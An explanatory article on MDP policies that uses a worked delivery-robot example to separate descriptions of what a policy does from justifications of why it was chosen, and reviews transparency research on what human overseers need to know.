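# Explaining the Policies of Markov Decision Processes: What the Policy Does and Why It Was Chosen

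## Markov decision processes, their policies, and a worked example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model for making a sequence of decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. It came out of operations research in the 1950s and is named after the mathematician Andrey Markov. Engineers now use MDPs in fields such as autonomous driving, healthcare and communication networks. A program called the planner uses the model to compute a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation in the model. The system then follows the policy. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* that the ability to explain such systems to people without technical training has not kept pace with the systems' adoption.

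Suppose a delivery robot leaves a depot in an office building and takes a long route instead of the shorter one through the hall. Its overseer, the person responsible for approving, monitoring, correcting or stopping it, sees this and wants to know what the robot is going to do and why it is taking the longer route. A what-explanation answers the first question by describing the robot's policy, and a why-explanation answers the second by justifying that policy.

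Such scenes are common in this literature. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) describes a mobile robot that takes a longer path through a building because that path is less intrusive and less likely to cause a collision. Nashed and colleagues describe a passenger in an autonomous car that has been stopped behind a truck for a long time. The car may be waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass it, or experiencing a technical fault, and the passenger cannot tell which.

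### The parts of the model

The delivery robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand. The robot has to carry one parcel from the depot to its destination. The hall is either quiet or busy for the whole trip, and the robot can tell which before it sets off.

At the depot the robot can "go round", which takes 5 minutes and always ends in delivery. Or it can go "through the hall", which takes 2 minutes, but people block its way with probability 0.1 if the hall is quiet and 0.6 if it is busy. A blocked robot can "wait", which takes 2 minutes, causes 2 points of disturbance to the people around it, and works half the time; if it fails, the robot is still blocked and must choose again. Or it can "push through", which takes 1 minute, causes 10 points of disturbance, and always works. Each minute and each point counts as a cost of 1.

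Every piece of an MDP is already in that description.

A **state** is everything the model records about the situation at the moment of a decision. It usually consists of **state factors**, variables whose values together make up the state. The robot's state has two factors, its location (at the depot, blocked in the hall, or delivered) and the condition of the hall (quiet or busy). Three locations and two hall conditions give six states. In two of them the parcel has arrived and the trip is over, so the robot has a decision to make in the other four.

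The **actions** are the options in each state. The **transition probabilities** give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. Going through a busy hall leads to delivery with probability 0.4 and to the blocked state with probability 0.6. The Markov property means that these probabilities can depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A robot that has waited three times has the same even chance on the fourth try as on the first. If real crowds thin out over time, the designer has to add a state factor that counts the tries or accept a slightly inaccurate model.

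The **reward** is a number that the model assigns to taking an action in a state. All the rewards here are negative because they represent costs, so the best total is the one closest to zero.

| State | Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, hall quiet | Through the hall | −2 | Delivered 0.9, blocked 0.1 |
| Depot, hall quiet | Go round | −5 | Delivered 1 |
| Depot, hall busy | Through the hall | −2 | Delivered 0.4, blocked 0.6 |
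| Depot, hall busy | Go round | −5 | Delivered 1 |
| Blocked (hall quiet or busy) | Wait | −4 | Delivered 0.5, still blocked 0.5 |
| Blocked (hall quiet or busy) | Push through | −11 | Delivered 1 |

One step of the model is one decision, however long it takes on the clock. Minutes come in only through the reward.

An MDP also assumes that the system can observe its current state. A robot that could not tell a quiet hall from a busy one would need a partially observable MDP, a harder kind of model.

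Many MDPs also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies rewards once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) points out that this is equivalent to the process having a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. The delivery example needs no discounting, because arrival ends the trip.

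This undiscounted kind of MDP is called a stochastic shortest path problem. Without discounting, a policy that might never reach the goal could accumulate infinite cost. The theory therefore relies on "proper" policies, which have a positive chance of reaching the goal within a bounded number of steps from any starting state (Francis-Staite, 2022, *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*). Every policy in the delivery example is proper, because even the least certain action, taking a busy hall, leads straight to delivery 40% of the time.

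### Policies, values and the solution

A policy assigns an action to each state. With four decision states and two actions in each, the robot has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, and the planner must find the best one.

To compare them it needs two quantities. The **value** of a state, V(s), is the total reward that the robot can expect from state s onwards if it follows a given policy. The **action value**, Q(s, a), is the total reward that it can expect if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. For the best policy the two fit together like this:

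Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over the actions a

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, and the sum runs over every state s′ that can come next. Substituting the second line into the first gives the Bellman optimality equation for action values. With discounting, the sum is multiplied by γ. The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, so it is easiest to start at the end of the trip and work backwards. Once the parcel has arrived, nothing more can happen, so the value is 0.

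Take the blocked robot first. Pushing through costs 1 minute and 10 points and ends the trip:

Q(blocked, push through) = −1 − 10 = −11

Waiting costs 2 minutes and 2 points, and half the time the robot is back where it started. Suppose that waiting is the best action, so that the robot will wait again each time it fails. Then the value V of being blocked satisfies

V = −4 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × V

which gives 0.5 V = −4, so V = −8. Put differently, an action that works half the time takes two tries on average, at a cost of 4 each. Since −8 is better than −11, the supposition holds and the robot should wait. Giving up after one failed wait and then pushing would come to −4 + 0.5 × (−11) = −9.5, which is better than pushing at once but worse than patience. Nothing here depends on whether the hall is quiet or busy, because that factor affects only the chance of getting stuck in the first place.

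With −8 in hand, the depot is simple:

Q(depot quiet, hall) = −2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−8) = −2.8

Q(depot busy, hall) = −2 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−8) = −6.8

Going round is −5 either way.

| State | First action | Its value | Second action | Its value | The policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, hall quiet | Through the hall | −2.8 | Go round | −5 | Through the hall |
| Depot, hall busy | Through the hall | −6.8 | Go round | −5 | Go round |
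| Blocked | Wait | −8 | Push through | −11 | Wait |

The policy is to take the hall if it is quiet, take the long way round if it is busy, and wait if blocked. The two routes would tie at a blocking probability of 0.375, since −2 − 8 × 0.375 = −5, so the hall is better only below that value.

The hand solution relied on a lucky guess that waiting would turn out best. A planner can avoid guessing by using value iteration, a standard method that starts from arbitrary values, such as zero for every state, and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state until the values settle. Francis-Staite presents the classic result that, for problems like this one, value iteration converges to the correct values from any starting point.

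In the delivery example, the estimate for the blocked state runs −4, −6, −7, −7.5 and approaches −8. At the busy depot, the estimate for taking the hall is −2 on the first pass, because it does not yet account for how bad being blocked is. On the second pass it is −4.4, still better than the −5 for going round. On the third it falls to −5.6 and the choice switches to going round, so a planner that stopped after two passes would send the robot into the crowd.

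### Expected visits

There is a second way to arrive at the same values, and it is often the more useful one for explanation. Instead of asking how good each state is, one can ask how often the robot will be in it. The **expected visits** to a state, which papers call its occupancy frequency and write λ, are the number of times a policy will reach that state on average, from a given start. In the undiscounted case the equation is

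λ(s′) = (1 if s′ is the start, otherwise 0) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) λ(s)

where π(s) is the action that the policy takes in state s, and the sum runs over all states s that the robot could have come from. Visits to a state come from starting there or from arriving there out of some other state (or out of the same one, after a failed wait). Multiplying visits by rewards and adding up gives the value of the policy from the starting state s₀:

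V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) R(s, π(s))

On a quiet trip, the robot visits the depot once. For the blocked state, λ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × λ, so λ = 0.2. The value is 1 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−4) = −2.8, the same as before.

If the robot took the hall on a busy day, its expected number of visits to the blocked state, λ, would satisfy λ = 0.6 + 0.5 × λ. This gives λ = 1.2 and a value of −2 + 1.2 × (−4) = −6.8. Under the policy the planner chose, the robot goes round on busy days, and its expected number of visits to the blocked state is 0.

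On a quiet trip, the robot has a 0.1 chance of getting blocked, but the expected number of visits to the blocked state is 0.2 because each failed wait counts as a new visit. Khan and colleagues warn that this expected frequency is not a probability and can exceed 1, as it does in the busy hall. They also add up visits over sets of states, such as all the states in which some factor has a particular value. This makes the idea practical for large models, because an overseer can ask how often the robot will be blocked at all without checking each kind of blocked state separately.

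Francis-Staite shows that a planner can also use expected visits to find a policy. The planner treats the expected visits to each pair of state and action as unknowns and looks for the set with the lowest total cost, on the condition that the visits to each state match the arrivals there. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. In each state, the policy takes the action that has visits in the solution, so the expected visits are enough to define a policy as well as describe where it leads.

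### Why a policy is hard to read

The delivery robot's policy fits into one sentence that an overseer could keep for reference, but policies in actual use are usually too complex to state so briefly.

Aircraft collision avoidance is perhaps the best documented case. These systems are the last layer of protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the older system, TCAS, ran on a large collection of if-then rules. For its successor, ACAS X, the designers used a probabilistic model and dynamic programming (the family of methods that includes value iteration) to derive a policy that balances safety against nuisance alerts. ACAS X is now an accepted international standard. The old rules were not transparent, however, as Katz and colleagues note that any change to them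 could affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that were hard to predict.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, study the version for drones. Its state has seven factors: the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, the distance between them, two angles, two speeds, and the system's previous advice. For horizontal manoeuvres, the system can give five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". The designers divided each continuous factor into between 10 and 41 levels, which gives 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states for each possible previous piece of advice. Each of the five has its own table, which holds an expected cost for every action in every state. Together, the tables contain about 2.2 billion numbers and take up several gigabytes. A person who checked one state per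 second, day and night, would need about 14 years to check every state in all five tables.

Compressing the tables does not solve this problem. Boniol and colleagues merged the repeated parts without changing any of the advice, but the diagram for one of the five tables still had 483,638 nodes. It also left out the costs behind the advice.

Even a course-planning problem can have a large state space. Khan and colleagues built an MDP that recommends courses to undergraduates over three terms. With 11 courses and 4 possible letter grades in each, it has 117.4 million states. The general reason, according to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), is that the table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Explaining a policy state by state is therefore impractical. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*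 (2020) calls this tedious or even infeasible for robots whose models have hundreds of thousands of states, far fewer than in the course and aircraft models.

Size is only part of the problem. Even an overseer who knows the whole policy doesn't know what will happen, because the policy fixes the action in each state but leaves the sequence of states to chance. On a quiet day the robot takes the hall and usually arrives in 2 minutes. But on one quiet-day trip in forty, people block the hall and the robot's first two waits fail, so the trip takes at least 8 minutes, when going round would have taken 5. The hall was still the right choice, but it looks like a mistake to someone watching that trip, and they can't tell from a single trip whether the choice was bad or only the outcome.

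The delay between an action and its payoff also makes a policy hard to understand. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues stress that each choice in a sequence has to account for all the future states it could lead to. At the busy depot, the hall costs 2 right away and going round costs 5, so the robot's choice makes no sense if we consider only the next step. The robot goes round to avoid the blocked state, so on a busy day the overseer never sees the state that justifies the detour, however long they watch.

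This is also why explanation methods built for one-off decisions are inadequate here. A method that scores the inputs to a decision could correctly identify the busy hall as a factor, but, as Baier and colleagues argue, it would not explain how the action serves the longer-term objective or how the system plans to deal with the consequences.

The action values, which the planner has already computed, show that going round beats a busy hall by 1.8, but they don't fully explain the choice. The figure −6.8 averages over trips that go smoothly and trips that get stuck, and it combines minutes with points of disturbance using a weighting the designer picked. Khan and colleagues make both complaints about MDPs in general: people have little intuition for the probability of an event several steps away, and the rewards mostly express preferences among states rather than something tangible like money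 or time.

Printing out the calculation would not help much either. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, could explain a conclusion by listing the rules they had applied to reach it. Khan and colleagues consider that approach infeasible for MDPs because the computation is too complex to explain directly. The calculation takes half a page for the delivery robot, but for the course adviser the same arithmetic would cover 117.4 million states, with every value depending on others.

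## Telling a what-explanation from a why-explanation

On a busy day, the overseer sees the robot set off on the long route and asks about it. One answer is "It goes round whenever the hall is busy." Another is "Going round costs 5, and the hall would cost 6.8 on average." Both are true, but the first describes the policy and the second justifies it. An overseer who confuses the two may approve a policy just because someone described it clearly.

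### A working test

A what-explanation depends only on the policy and the behaviour it produces. A why-explanation also depends on what made the policy preferable, such as the rewards, the probabilities or the weaker alternatives. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the explanation would still hold if the designer changed a robot's rewards but its behaviour stayed the same. A what-explanation would still be true, but a why-explanation might be false or no longer give a good reason for the policy.

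Suppose the designer doubles the weight on disturbance, so that each point subtracts 2 from the reward. The reward for a wait is now −2 − 4 = −6, which makes the blocked state worth −12 instead of −8. Pushing through drops to −21, so waiting is still better. The busy hall is then worth −2 + 0.6 × (−12) = −9.2, and going round is still worth −5. The quiet hall is worth −3.2, so the robot still takes it. The policy is the same in every state, so any correct description of it is still correct. But the margin for going round when the hall is busy has grown from 1.8 to 4.2, and the explanation "the hall would cost 6.8" is no longer true.

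The policy is optimal for any weight between 0.5 and 6.5. The robot should push through when blocked if the weight is lower, and avoid even a quiet hall if it is higher. So someone who has only the description can't tell whether the designer valued a point of disturbance at half a minute or at six minutes.

Probabilities can appear in either kind of explanation. "On a quiet day it usually arrives in 2 minutes" is a what-explanation because it uses the 0.9 chance of a clear hall only to work out where the policy leads. The 0.6 chance of being blocked in a busy hall belongs in a why-explanation, because this policy never enters a busy hall and the number affects only the alternative.

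A what-explanation can also be true of a bad policy. "It always takes the hall and pushes through anyone in its way" could be a complete and accurate description of a robot, but nothing in the model would justify what that robot does on a busy day. Its expected total would then be −2 + 0.6 × (−11) = −8.6, much worse than going round.

### Sorting the hard cases

The wording of a question doesn't reliably show what kind of answer it needs. "When do you wait?" is an easy case. The robot waits whenever it is blocked, and the policy alone is enough to give that answer.

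The question "What if the hall were busy?", asked on a quiet day, also needs only a what-explanation, because the policy already has an action for that state, going round. Miller's (2017) survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, groups what-if questions with how-questions because answering them means simulating a change in the situation. With a policy, this only requires looking up the action for the changed state.

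Two similar questions do need a why-explanation. "What if you had taken the busy hall anyway?" changes the action instead of the situation. The answer is that the hall is worth −6.8 and the chosen route −5, which is a reason for not taking the hall. "What if people blocked a busy hall only 3 times in 10?" changes the model, so the planner has to solve the problem again. The hall is now worth −4.4 and the planner switches to it, which shows the overseer that the original choice depended on the 0.6 probability of people blocking a busy hall.

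*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction, using a self-driving car that stops for pedestrians. "If the pedestrians were not crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause of the stop. The reason for stopping becomes clear when the action is changed instead, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians."

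"Which state factors matter?" can mean "which factors change the action?" or "how do they affect the choice?" The policy is enough to answer the first question: the hall's condition changes the action at the depot but not in the blocked state. An answer to the second has to include the higher chance of being blocked on busy days and the cost of 8 that follows. A factor can also affect the cost without affecting the action. For example, if people blocked a busy hall only 30% of the time, the robot would take the hall every day, even though the expected cost would be 4.4 on busy days and 2.8 on quiet ones.

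A person who asks "Why not the hall?" is asking for a why-explanation. The hall is the foil, the alternative to the route the robot chose, so the answer must compare the values of the two routes.

"Because the hall is busy" counts as a what-explanation, although it sounds like a why-explanation and names a cause of the detour. It would be equally true of a robot that avoided busy halls for no good reason, so it doesn't show that going round was the better choice. It is still a good answer to "Why did you go round today when you took the hall yesterday?", because answering that question only requires explaining the difference between the two days.

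"What are you trying to do?" is the hardest question to classify because its answer can belong to either kind. "Deliver the parcel" is a what-explanation, since it describes where the behaviour leads. "Deliver it as quickly and with as little disturbance as possible" draws on the rewards, so it is the beginning of a why-explanation.

### One action or the whole policy

Both kinds of explanation can cover a single action or an entire policy. To justify going round on a busy day, the robot needs one comparison, −5 against −6.8. To justify the whole policy, it has to show that the chosen action is best in all four decision states, by margins of 2.2 at the quiet depot, 1.8 at the busy depot and 3 in each of the two blocked states. Listing every state this way is practical only for a small model.

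Even the justification of one action depends on the rest of the policy. The busy hall is worth −6.8 if the policy is to wait when blocked. If the policy were to push through instead, the hall would be worth −8.6 and the case for going round would be stronger.

### The decision, the algorithm and the model

An overseer might also want to know about something other than the decision. Baier and colleagues list three things an explanation can address: the sequence of decisions and what influenced it, the algorithm that makes the decisions, and the environment as the system's model represents it.

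"Why did you go round?" is a question about the delivery robot's decision. "Why did you need three passes to find this route?" is about the algorithm, value iteration, and "Why is the chance of being blocked 0.6?" is about the model. The answer to the last question depends on how the designer estimated the number, so it can't be found in the policy or the rewards.

A why-explanation therefore justifies the choice only if we take the model as given. If people in the real hall step aside far more often than the designer assumed, the comparison of −5 with −6.8 is still correct arithmetic, but the detour wastes time.

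Justifying a decision also differs from reporting how the system reached it. In the definition Miller adopts, a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how it was made. "Going round costs less on average" is a sound justification whether the planner used value iteration, a linear program or a random choice that happened to be right, although a report of the computation would differ in each case.

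Someone deciding whether to let the robot out of the depot mostly needs the justification for its choice. An engineer who suspects a bug needs the report of the computation, because a broken planner can still make a good choice. With an MDP the two often overlap, since the action values in the justification are also the final results of the computation. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) explains the computation by representing the steps needed to derive a policy as a causal model and searching that model for the variables that caused an action. Khan and colleagues aim to justify the choice with a minimal set of statements that together prove it correct.

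Justification on its own is risky. Miller notes that when an explanation is meant to win trust, a persuasive account could seem more useful than the true cause. That might suit whoever built the system, but an overseer who has to catch mistakes needs the true cause.

### What people expect from a why-explanation

The idea that a why-explanation involves alternatives comes from philosophy and psychology. One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else (the foil), even if they don't name the foil. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason for doing either.

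Similarly, "Because it has a parcel to deliver" explains why the robot left the depot instead of staying there, but not why it went around the hall instead of through it, since both routes lead to delivery.

Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event and instead pick out one or two causes that bear on the question. An explanation of why the robot avoids the busy hall need only mention the likely blockage and the delay it would cause. The 0.1 for a quiet hall is irrelevant. Miller adds that citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes, so "people often get in the way there, and waiting for them takes time" may work better than "0.6", even though the planner used the number.

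Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, turn Miller's findings into a program that explains nurse schedules. The program changes the assignment that the user asks about and looks for penalties that the change would bring. Leaving one nurse on a night shift that needs three, for instance, costs 7 penalty points, so avoiding that shortage becomes the reason for the original schedule. (In their paper a "policy" is a rule or norm that the system should obey, which is a different thing from the policy of an MDP.)

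A second influence is the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on how people explain behaviour. In *Folk Theory of Mind*, Malle (2005) found that about 80% of people's explanations of intentional actions cite reasons, meaning the beliefs, desires and values in light of which someone acted. The rest cite the background to those reasons, as in "Anne invited Ben because she is friendly", or whatever made the action possible, such as skill or practice. People explain unintentional behaviour simply by citing causes.

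In Malle's account, reasons have two defining features. They are subjective, so "she thought she was late" explains why someone rushed off even if she had plenty of time. They are also rational, meaning that the reasons for an action together make it a reasonable thing to do.

In an MDP, rewards roughly correspond to the desires in a reason, and transition probabilities to the beliefs. The probability of 0.6 explains the detour even if the real hall would have been clear, just as a mistaken belief can explain why someone hurried. The Bellman equation then shows that the action is reasonable. "The designer made a point of disturbance equal to a minute" gives background to the reason, and "a wheel slipped" would give only a cause. The comparison concerns only which facts an answer should contain and doesn't require the robot to have a mind.

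### How recent work draws the line

Gyevnar and colleagues draw nearly the same boundary as the test above. In their scheme, teleological explanations refer to purposes, mechanistic ones to preceding causes, and counterfactual ones to how things could have gone differently. Their fourth category, description, is "not strictly an explanation at all", but they include it because people often offer descriptions when asked to explain.

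They also tested which explanations people prefer. In their first study, 54 people watched short animations of driving and explained one car's behaviour. In the second, 382 other people rated those explanations. The raters scored explanations written in answer to a question about the car's goal higher than counterfactual ones, and how purposeful an explanation seemed best predicted its rated quality. This supports giving people reasons, but it doesn't show that people prefer reasons to descriptions, because the researchers left descriptions out of the second study.

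Saulières (2026) uses "what" differently in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers on systems that learn their policies by trial and error. In the survey, "what" refers to the thing a method explains (a policy, a sequence of events or one action), and "how" refers to the way the method explains it. A justification of a single action would therefore have both a "what" and a "how". Saulières also finds that researchers don't agree on how to classify these methods, so a paper's own labels aren't enough to tell which kind of explanation it offers.

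Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue in *BXRL* that explanations usually target either a single action, which is too narrow to account for a habit, or the whole policy, which is too broad. Their example is a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of queries, a pattern that is strange even though any one of those choices may be fine.

They therefore make a behaviour the thing to be explained. They define a behaviour measure as any function m that takes a policy π and returns a number, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. For the delivery robot, a measure of its preference for the detour could be

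m(π) = π(go round | depot, busy) − π(through the hall | depot, busy)

where each term is the probability that the policy picks that action in that state. The planner's policy scores 1 − 0 = 1, and it still scores 1 after the designer doubles the weight on disturbance. The measure is thus a what-explanation in numerical form, and "Why is m high?" is the matching why-question. It is narrower than what-explanations in general, because it leaves out the consequences of the actions.

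Rachum and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated car on a motorway. During training, the car first learns to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right. Later it speeds up and crashes more often. They measure this tendency to crash using six situations in which the car's action leads to a crash two steps later. The car develops the tendency because the extra speed adds more reward than the extra crashes take away.

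So far BXRL is a way of posing the question. Rachum and colleagues suggest how to answer it with three existing methods but haven't implemented any of them. Choosing the situations to measure is also difficult. If a measure of overtaking covers only what a car does 20 metres behind another vehicle, it will miss a car that overtakes at 10 metres.

### The objection that descriptions already contain reasons

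What-explanations and why-explanations can overlap. "The robot is delivering a parcel" describes what the robot is doing, but also tells the listener what the trip is for. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) answers "why would you take this action at this state?" from observations of a system's behaviour, without access to its reward function. If behaviour alone can reveal reasons, one could argue that the distinction is too blurred to be useful and that a what-explanation is enough.

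*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a "ladder of intentions" in which each level causes the one below. On this view, a policy explains an action, desires explain a policy, and priorities explain which desires come first. "It goes round whenever the hall is busy" can therefore answer a why-question about today's trip by showing that the detour was not a glitch. But it can't answer the question one level up, whether the rule itself is a good one.

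A goal is also not always enough to justify a policy. All 16 of the robot's possible policies eventually deliver the parcel, including the one that pushes through crowds, so the goal of delivery is no reason to prefer one over another. A justification for the detour must also refer to the minutes each policy takes and the disturbance it causes.

The method of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues doesn't avoid this problem, because a person has to propose the goals that the system might be pursuing. If the person proposes a different goal, the answer to "why?" can change while the observed behaviour stays the same. Montese also points out that the method scores an intention by the probability that the system will fulfil it, so a high score may mean that the system's choices favour the goal or merely that the goal is easy to reach.

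The same sentence can thus be a what-explanation for one question and part of a why-explanation for another. An explanation can also combine the two. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* first describes the expected consequences of a policy, then compares them with those of alternatives. Which part an overseer needs depends on their question.

| The overseer's question | The answer it needs | For the delivery robot |
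|---|---|---|
| What will you do now? | What-explanation of one action | Go round |
| When do you wait? | What-explanation of the policy | Whenever it is blocked |
| What if the hall were busy? | What-explanation for another state | It would go round |
| Which factors change your action at the depot? | What-explanation of the policy | The condition of the hall |
| What are you trying to do? | What-explanation, or the start of a why-explanation if it includes the rewards | Deliver the parcel, with little delay or disturbance |
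| Why not the hall? | Why-explanation of one action | On a busy day it costs 6.8 on average, against 5 |
| Why this policy? | Why-explanation of the policy | Its action is the best one in all four decision states |
| How did you work that out? | Account of the algorithm | Value iteration, until the values settled |
| Why is the chance of being blocked 0.6? | Account of the model | How the designer estimated it |

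## Finding out what the overseer needs to know

It is safer to work out what an overseer needs to know from the decision they have to make than from the question they ask. The decision determines what they must know, how soon and how precisely, whereas the question can be a poor guide. For example, someone who sees the robot standing still in the hall may ask "Why have you stopped?" when they need to decide whether to clear a path for it. A full account of why waiting is better than pushing through would answer their question but wouldn't help them decide.

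### Five decisions

An overseer can approve a policy before the system runs, intervene while it runs, correct its objectives, debug its model, or judge an incident afterwards. For a small robot, one person may do all five jobs. The table below is based on reasoning about what each decision involves, not on an experiment.

| Decision | Time available | What-explanation needed | Why-explanation needed |
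|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a policy | Hours or days | The whole policy in summary, its rare cases, and where it leads | A comparison with the main alternatives |
| Intervene during a trip | Seconds | The current action and what will probably follow | One short reason at most |
| Correct the objectives | Hours | What the policy would become under new rewards | How much each reward counted in the choice |
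| Debug the model | Days | The states where the behaviour looks wrong | Every probability, reward and value behind the choice |
| Judge an incident | Days or weeks | What the system observed and did, step by step | The options it had at the time and their values |

Suppose a building manager has to approve the delivery robot. The one-sentence policy (hall if quiet, round if busy, wait if blocked) covers most of what they need. They should also learn that one quiet-day trip in forty will take at least 8 minutes, or the first late parcel will look like a fault. A clear description can't show that a policy is good, so they also need a comparison, for instance with a robot that always goes round. That robot would never disturb anyone, but its cost on a quiet day would be 5 instead of 2.8.

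The overseer has no time for any of this once the robot is blocked and they have to choose between leaving it alone and ordering it to push through. A useful message would be "Waiting for people to move, about 4 more minutes on average." Pushing through would take 1 minute and cause 10 points of disturbance, while waiting causes 4 points on average, and an overseer with an urgent parcel can decide from those numbers alone. A reason is worth the extra seconds mainly when it can expose a mistake. If the robot sets off on the long route with the message "hall busy" and the overseer can see that the hall is empty, they know at once that a sensor is wrong.

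Correcting the objectives depends much more on reasons. Many different weights on disturbance produce the same behaviour, so a designer who meant to enter 6 but typed 1 could watch the robot for a year without noticing the mistake. To find it, they need to see how much of the 6.8 for the busy hall comes from minutes and how much from disturbance. After choosing a new weight, the designer needs a what-explanation again to check what the change will do.

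An engineer debugging the model can spend days on it and needs finer detail than anyone else, because the error may be in one number, such as the 0.6 chance of being blocked, that a summary for the manager would rightly leave out.

Incidents are harder to explain because, as Nashed and colleagues point out, neither their method nor the others they compare it with can explain the outcome of an uncertain action. These methods can show why the robot entered a quiet hall, but not why three people were standing in it. An investigator therefore has to judge the choice by the probabilities the robot was using at the time, so someone must have saved the model and policy as they were that day. Otherwise the investigator may get a justification that is sound for a later version of the model but irrelevant to the incident.

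### The transparency model

The best-known attempt to identify what an overseer needs to know came from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how well a person grasps a changing environment. Endsley distinguished perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these into three levels of information that an interface should provide about an autonomous system.

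- **Level 1** covers the system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers its projections: the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and how uncertain these are.

For the delivery robot on a busy day, level 1 might be "I am going round to deliver the parcel", level 2 "People block a busy hall 6 times in 10, and being blocked carries an average penalty of 8", and level 3 "I will arrive in 5 minutes, with no disturbance."

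Level 1 is a what-explanation and level 2 is a why-explanation. Level 3 describes where the policy leads, so it is also a what-explanation, but it becomes half of a why-explanation when the overseer sees the same projection for the hall. A higher level therefore doesn't give a deeper justification.

The levels don't have to build on one another either. In Endsley's theory, awareness accumulates from one level to the next, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate aspects of transparency. They suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its projected outcome. The message to the overseer of the blocked robot contains exactly these two.

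They also do not expect more transparency to produce more trust. An operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. The aim is for the operator to accept the system's suggestions when they are right and override them when they are wrong, so a display that lowers trust can be a success.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews tests of the model in three research programmes. In one programme, people watched a simulated battlefield for threats while monitoring a robot that carried a squad's supplies. They understood the reasons for the robot's actions better when the display had all three levels than when it had only the first two. This is a little surprising, because the third level added information about outcomes, not reasons. Perhaps people understand the reason for an action more easily when they know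 its expected outcome. Also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between the displays.

In the second programme, an assistant proposed plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, and student participants accepted or rejected them. Participants did best with all three levels, and were also best at following good recommendations and refusing bad ones. In a later version of the experiment, people again performed best with the most information, but they took longer to respond. Someone approving a plan usually has time for this, but someone about to stop a vehicle may not.

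The third programme found that adding detail to an explanation can undo its benefit. Participants guided a convoy while a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw the reason with the age of the information, "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". The plain reason improved people's choices and made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically. The third group did about as badly as the group that saw no reason. The researchers suspect that people were unsure how to interpret "1 hour", since fog reported an hour ago may or may not still be there.

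In a follow-up, participants also had information about both routes. This time, reasons helped little and seemed to hurt the performance of people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency. So how much a reason helps depends partly on what the overseer can already see.

### What a car should announce before it brakes

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared the two kinds of message. In a simulator, 64 students with driving licences drove a 12-kilometre course for about half an hour. The car braked by itself for obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

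The first message, which the researchers call a "how" message, is a what-explanation. The second, their "why" message, is a why-explanation, but just barely. Like "the hall is busy", it only states a fact about the situation. It works as a reason because every driver already knows why hitting an obstacle is bad. The delivery robot's overseer doesn't already know how bad it is for the robot to be blocked, so they would learn less from the equivalent message.

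Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so 1.06 times, the fewest of the four groups. Among drivers who didn't hear the action, hearing the reason made no difference to this measure. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" led drivers to feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to the steering, which was still their job. The message also left them wondering why the car was braking.

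The message with both parts was the safest, but drivers who heard it reported the most anxiety, annoyance and frustration. Those who heard only the reason reported the least. The researchers attribute the difference to drivers having to process two things at a moment when they need to react. They recommend giving both parts when safety is at stake and only the reason at other times.

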